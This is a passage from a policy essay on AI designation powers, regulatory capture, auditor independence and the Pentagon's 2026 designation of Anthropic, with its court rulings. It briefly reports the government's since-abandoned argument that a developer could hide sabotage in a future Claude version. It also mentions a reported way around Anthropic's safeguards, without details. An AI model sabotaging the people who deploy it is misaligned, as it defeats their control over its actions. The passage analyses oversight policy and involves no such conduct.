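A compromise would let the Secretary issue a provisional order first and let the developer ask a court to suspend it after, say, seven days. By then the judge would have had time to read the evidence, and a bad order would cost the developer one week of sales instead of six.

### Models that cannot be recalled

An order works only while somebody controls the model. Section 8 is meant to extend that control by applying an order to modified versions of the model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them on the restricted activity, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights and runs them alone.

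The Kill Switch Act has a related problem. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so a duty to keep every covered model under control could amount to a ban on publishing its weights. If the sponsors intend that, they should say so, because it would be one of the bill's largest effects.

The developer of a restricted model might also argue that an order is pointless because a downloadable rival gives attackers the same help. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this argument, since its definition of catastrophic risk does not exclude information merely because people can get it from another AI model. But help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and a court might decide that help from a free model is publicly available. Congress should make the two clauses consistent.

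For open-weight models, most of the power's value is in the days before release, which the July bill handles badly. A developer must publish a safety report no later than it releases a model's weights, so the Secretary may get no warning. If the Secretary does learn of a planned release, the required notice could prompt the developer to release the weights immediately. The exception to the notice requirement depends on how imminent the risk is, not on whether notice would defeat the order. Congress could add an exception for cases in which the developer might release the weights, and require developers to tell the government about any planned release several weeks ahead.

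## Arbitrary designation, capture and the safeguards against them

An official who can stop a model within days can also stop the wrong one, or leave a dangerous one alone. This can happen in three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another:

- An official designates a model without adequate reasons, perhaps after misreading the evidence. Nobody need have bad intentions.
- An official designates a model or developer for political ends, such as punishing criticism. The written reasons may still look respectable.
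- A private interest steers the decision. This is capture, and it includes persuading a regulator not to designate a model that meets the trigger.

### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $1 a year and gives four firms $25 million each. No household will fight over a dollar, but each firm can afford lobbyists and campaign contributions. Stigler thought firms used such influence to get subsidies, fix prices, hold back substitutes and keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

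Nearly every rule benefits some firm, so it is easy to see capture everywhere. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), ask for stricter evidence. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could contradict;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry wanted the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

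They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does some good.

An AI developer could gain from capture by persuading a regulator not to designate its model. A large developer might also want a designation that covers everyone, because compliance would burden smaller competitors more. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 40% for one with $50 million. A duty to cut off dangerous users would hurt open-weight developers even more, since they cannot cut off anyone who has downloaded the model.

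Private and public interests can also coincide. A company that sells access to a closed model would profit from a ban on publishing the weights of models that can write attack code, but the ban might still be right, because nobody can recall published weights. Carpenter and Moss's test helps because it starts with the public interest rather than with who profits. A court or auditor could check whether the regulator had treated open and closed models alike when their test results were the same, after allowing for how easily each developer could limit misuse.

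The June export controls on Anthropic's models show how little a suspicious fact can prove. The controls apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon sells competing models but is also one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it is hard to tell whether it stood to gain from the controls. A responsible company should also report a real flaw, whatever its interests. On the public evidence, this case does not pass the test.

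### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best evidence on how an American official might misuse a designation power comes from a dispute over military contracts. In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

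#### From contract dispute to designation

The facts here come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

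- 24 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security.
- 26 February: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.
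- 2 March: Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memorandum justifying the designation.
- 3 March: Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- 4 March: Anthropic received notice. Michael emailed the company that day to say that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

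Hegseth used two statutes, and the law firm Jones Walker explains that each led to a different court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
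| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

Michael's main argument was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government dropped this argument in court. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before deployment. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The only remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic.

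#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the designation. This was easy to show because Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had kept quiet, but it could not, partly because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

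Lin also found that Hegseth had broken the rules meant to prevent arbitrary designations. The statute requires a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the defense secretary must explain to Congress which measures he considered. In six identical letters to congressional committees, Hegseth asserted that no such measures were available but did not discuss any. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it.

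She read § 3252 as a law against covert sabotage that does not cover a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She called the designation arbitrary and capricious because officials had announced the result before assembling the evidence and changed their reasons during the lawsuit. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

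The judgment is an encouraging sign of what courts can do, but these officials made the case unusually easy. They had denounced the company on social media an hour apart, and one of them had included the company's press statements in the official justification. An official with the same motive who wrote only about technical risk would be much harder to catch.

#### The appeals ruling

The Washington appeals court reached the opposite result under the other statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

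The majority had a reasonable point about deference, since an army should not have to rely on a supplier it distrusts and judges know little about which software is safe to use in a war. The same panel refused to suspend the designation in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the panel weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict. But ordinary contracting rules already let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic. The Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the Pentagon chose a rarely used security statute instead.

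The technical argument for the designation is weaker. During oral argument in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large AI model, so it does not explain why the Pentagon designated this one. If every developer meets a trigger, the official can choose a target for any reason. The sample clause that let a Secretary designate "any" model above 10^26 operations has the same problem.

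On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, an industry group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

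Even if the ruling stands, it may not help a civilian AI regulator much. The Pentagon was deciding what to buy, and courts give the military more latitude than they would give a Commerce Secretary who stopped a company from selling to the public. But government lawyers would surely cite the ruling in defence of any AI designation that mentions national security. Congress could make arbitrary designations harder to defend by requiring the regulator to show why the model is more dangerous than similar models it has left alone.

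The case is not good evidence of capture. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, so a rival did benefit. But neither judgment was based on any lobbying by OpenAI, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Lin's findings are evidence of inadequate reasons and a political motive.

### Dependence on developers

Even an honest regulator can adopt developers' views, because developers hold most of the evidence and employ most of the experts.

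#### Redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. In the version published on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

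That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to competitors. Even so, the company under assessment decided how much of the case outsiders could check. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A regulator that relied only on what developers publish could miss a danger that an outside evaluator had already found.

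The FRONTIER Act partly solves this problem. A developer may redact published reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The bill is less clear about the yearly audit that checks whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. One clause tells the developer to send the government the redacted audit report, and another lets the Under Secretary see a redacted report on request. This seems to contradict the general rule requiring unredacted copies, and a developer would prefer the reading that lets it send only the redacted report. Congress should make clear that the Under Secretary is entitled to the unredacted one.

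#### Who pays the auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also require the largest developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess their safety measures continuously. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must disclose its funding, and its lead assessor must certify that it has no conflicts of interest. It must report to the developer and the government simultaneously at least every six months, and describe any limits on its access. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the organisation loses its independence.

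These rules are serious, but the developer still chooses and pays its assessor. If only four developers were large enough to need an assessor, one that lost a client would lose a quarter of its possible market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies had a similar incentive to please the banks that paid them.

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report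 falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Assessing an AI model is harder than measuring pollution, but Congress could still adopt random assignment and central payment.

The bill relies more on punishment. An organisation loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives assessors a good reason not to hide faults, but also a reason to report every conceivable fault to protect themselves. A regulator with few staff might not be able to tell which faults matter.

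#### The regulator's own staff

A single line in the July bill's definitions establishes the office that would do all this. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary for AI Security, without Senate confirmation. The Constitution lets Congress allow this for junior officers, but other under secretaries of commerce need the Senate's approval, and this one would supervise some of the richest companies in the world. An appointee whom the Secretary alone can choose and dismiss would also find it hard to resist pressure to make a political designation.

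Money is a bigger problem. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and would have let it pay technical experts more than the usual government scale. The July bill does neither for the new office. The office could charge fees, but they would cover little more than the cost of registering large developers. Yet within 180 days of the bill becoming law, it would have to write rules for safety frameworks, auditor licensing and model changes, and set up systems for reporting incidents and risks.

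An office like this would probably rely on the judgement of developers and their auditors, even if nobody lobbied it. It would also lose staff to them. Studies disagree on whether this "revolving door" makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. A long ban on joining AI companies might therefore deter good recruits without making the regulator much tougher. Higher pay would help the office keep its staff and rely less on outside judgement.

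### What each safeguard does, and how long it takes

Most safeguards work well against only one or two of the three failures. They also differ in how long they hold up a designation:

| Safeguard | Works best against | Works badly against | Delay before a designation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Inadequate reasons | Reasons invented afterwards | A day or more |
| Expert panel | Inadequate reasons, political ends | Experts with ties to industry | About four weeks, or none if it reports later |
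| Notice and hearing | Inadequate reasons | Officials who have already decided | Days for a written reply, about a month for a hearing |
| Fast court review | Inadequate reasons, political ends | Decisions not to designate | None, unless the court suspends the designation |
| Sunset | Mistakes that nobody corrects | Developers that can simply wait | None |
| Removal from the list | Outdated designations | Capture | None |
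| Disapproval by Congress | Political ends | A president who supports the decision | None for an order, usually 60 days for a major rule |

The order of these steps matters more than their number. If a regulator had to allow five days for a written reply, four weeks for a panel, 30 days for a hearing and 60 days for Congress, one after another, it would have to wait 123 days before acting. That is more than half the six to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up with the leading models in hacking skill. If only the written reply had to come first, the regulator could act after five days and complete the other steps afterwards.

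#### Reasons, panels and hearings

Published reasons take very little time to write; Michael wrote his in one business day. Their value depends on how specific they have to be. Because § 3252 required Hegseth to address less intrusive measures, Lin could see that he had not discussed any. An AI law could similarly require the regulator to list the tests it relied on, the similar models it considered and the milder restrictions it rejected. It could also require an official other than the one dealing with the developer to assess the risk.

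An expert panel brings in people whose jobs do not depend on the Secretary. Britain's drug council aims to advise within 20 working days, and the EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission without being asked. Officials can ignore both bodies, but an official who overrules public advice has to explain why. Panels protect less reliably against capture than against arbitrary designation, because many leading AI researchers have worked for a large developer, received its funding or own its shares. Excluding them all would leave a panel with less expertise, so it is more practical to disclose these ties and bar members from cases involving their own funders.

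A chance to reply is probably the most useful protection against honest mistakes. Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding about access to deployed models if anyone had asked. In August 2026 the Washington appeals court ruled in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. It held that, unless there was a particular need for urgency, the government first had to notify the company, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply. These steps should add only a few days. The Pentagon claimed urgency when it designated Anthropic under § 4713, yet it gave its own departments up to 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic did not receive a decision on its request for reconsideration until June, three months after the designation.

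#### Courts, and decisions not to act

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the appeals court in Washington took 200 days even though it had put its case on a fast schedule. A company without Anthropic's revenue might have gone out of business in that time. Deadlines for courts to set a schedule and to decide the case would reduce this risk, but the U.S. House bill's rules for emergency orders only partly provide them.

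A more basic weakness of judicial review is that a designated developer will sue, but there may be nobody who can sue when a regulator wrongly leaves a model alone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. Courts can review a refusal to make a rule, but they defer heavily to the agency. Judicial review therefore pushes a regulator worried about being sued towards inaction, which is also what a developer trying to avoid designation wants.

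Congress could correct some of this imbalance by letting outsiders petition for a designation. The regulator would have, say, 60 days to grant the petition or publish its reasons for refusing, and a court could review a refusal. To prevent developers from using petitions to harass competitors, the law could require petitioners to provide evidence of a dangerous capability and disclose who paid for the petition.

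#### Sunsets and removal

A sunset clause stops a bad designation from lasting forever, whatever caused it. It does little for a company that the designation ruins in the first month, and it gives developers a reason to wait for the designation to expire. It can also end a restriction that is still needed, as the lapse of the chemical-facility programme showed.

A removal procedure makes the regulator look at the evidence again. The council of financial regulators that can put nonbank companies under Federal Reserve supervision has to review each designation at least once a year. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014, and by the end of 2018 none remained:

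- GE Capital sold businesses until its assets had fallen by more than half, and the council released it in 2016.
- MetLife won in court in 2016, partly because the council had not considered the cost of designating it. The government later dropped its appeal.
- The council released the insurers AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, after a new administration had taken office.

GE Capital's release shows how removal should work, because the company reduced its risk to escape the stricter rules. An AI developer could similarly earn its release by repairing its safeguards. The decisions to release AIG and Prudential are harder to interpret. Both companies wanted to be released and a friendlier administration released them, which could reflect either capture or an honest change of policy. To tell which, Carpenter and Moss would ask what a disinterested regulator would have decided on the same evidence,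 and whether the companies' lobbying changed the result.

A regulator should explain removing a designation as fully as making one, and outsiders should be able to challenge the removal. Otherwise developers will concentrate their lobbying on removals, which will be easier to obtain.

#### Disapproval by Congress

Congress often gave agencies broad powers and kept a veto for itself, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Immigration and Naturalization Service had let Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, stay in the United States, but the House of Representatives passed a resolution reversing that decision. The Court ruled that the resolution was a legislative act, so it needed the approval of both houses and had to go to the president.

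Since then, Congress has had trouble stopping a president who wants to keep a power. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. An AI designation made to please the president would probably survive the same way.

The Congressional Review Act lets the Senate vote to reject a rule by a simple majority without a filibuster, but the president can still veto the rejection. Before 2017 Congress had used the Act successfully only once, in 2001, to reject a rule on workplace injuries. A new president and Congress then used it 16 times in 2017 and 2018, almost always to cancel the previous administration's rules.

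The Act does not cover orders, or rules that apply only to particular parties, so Congress could not use it to reject the designation of a single developer's model. Once Congress has rejected a rule, the agency cannot issue another in "substantially the same" form unless a new law authorizes it. If Congress rejected a rule designating a hacking capability because the evidence was weak, the regulator might be unable to designate that capability a year later, even with much better evidence. An AI statute could expressly let the regulator try to designate a capability again when the evidence had materially changed.

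Congress could reverse the default by making a designation expire after, say, 90 days unless both houses passed a law to continue it. This is constitutional after *Chadha*, and it would end a political designation even if the president supported it. But a developer could then escape a designation just by delaying the vote in one house. Given how long AI bills waited for a House vote in 2026, a sound designation could easily expire because nobody had scheduled a vote.
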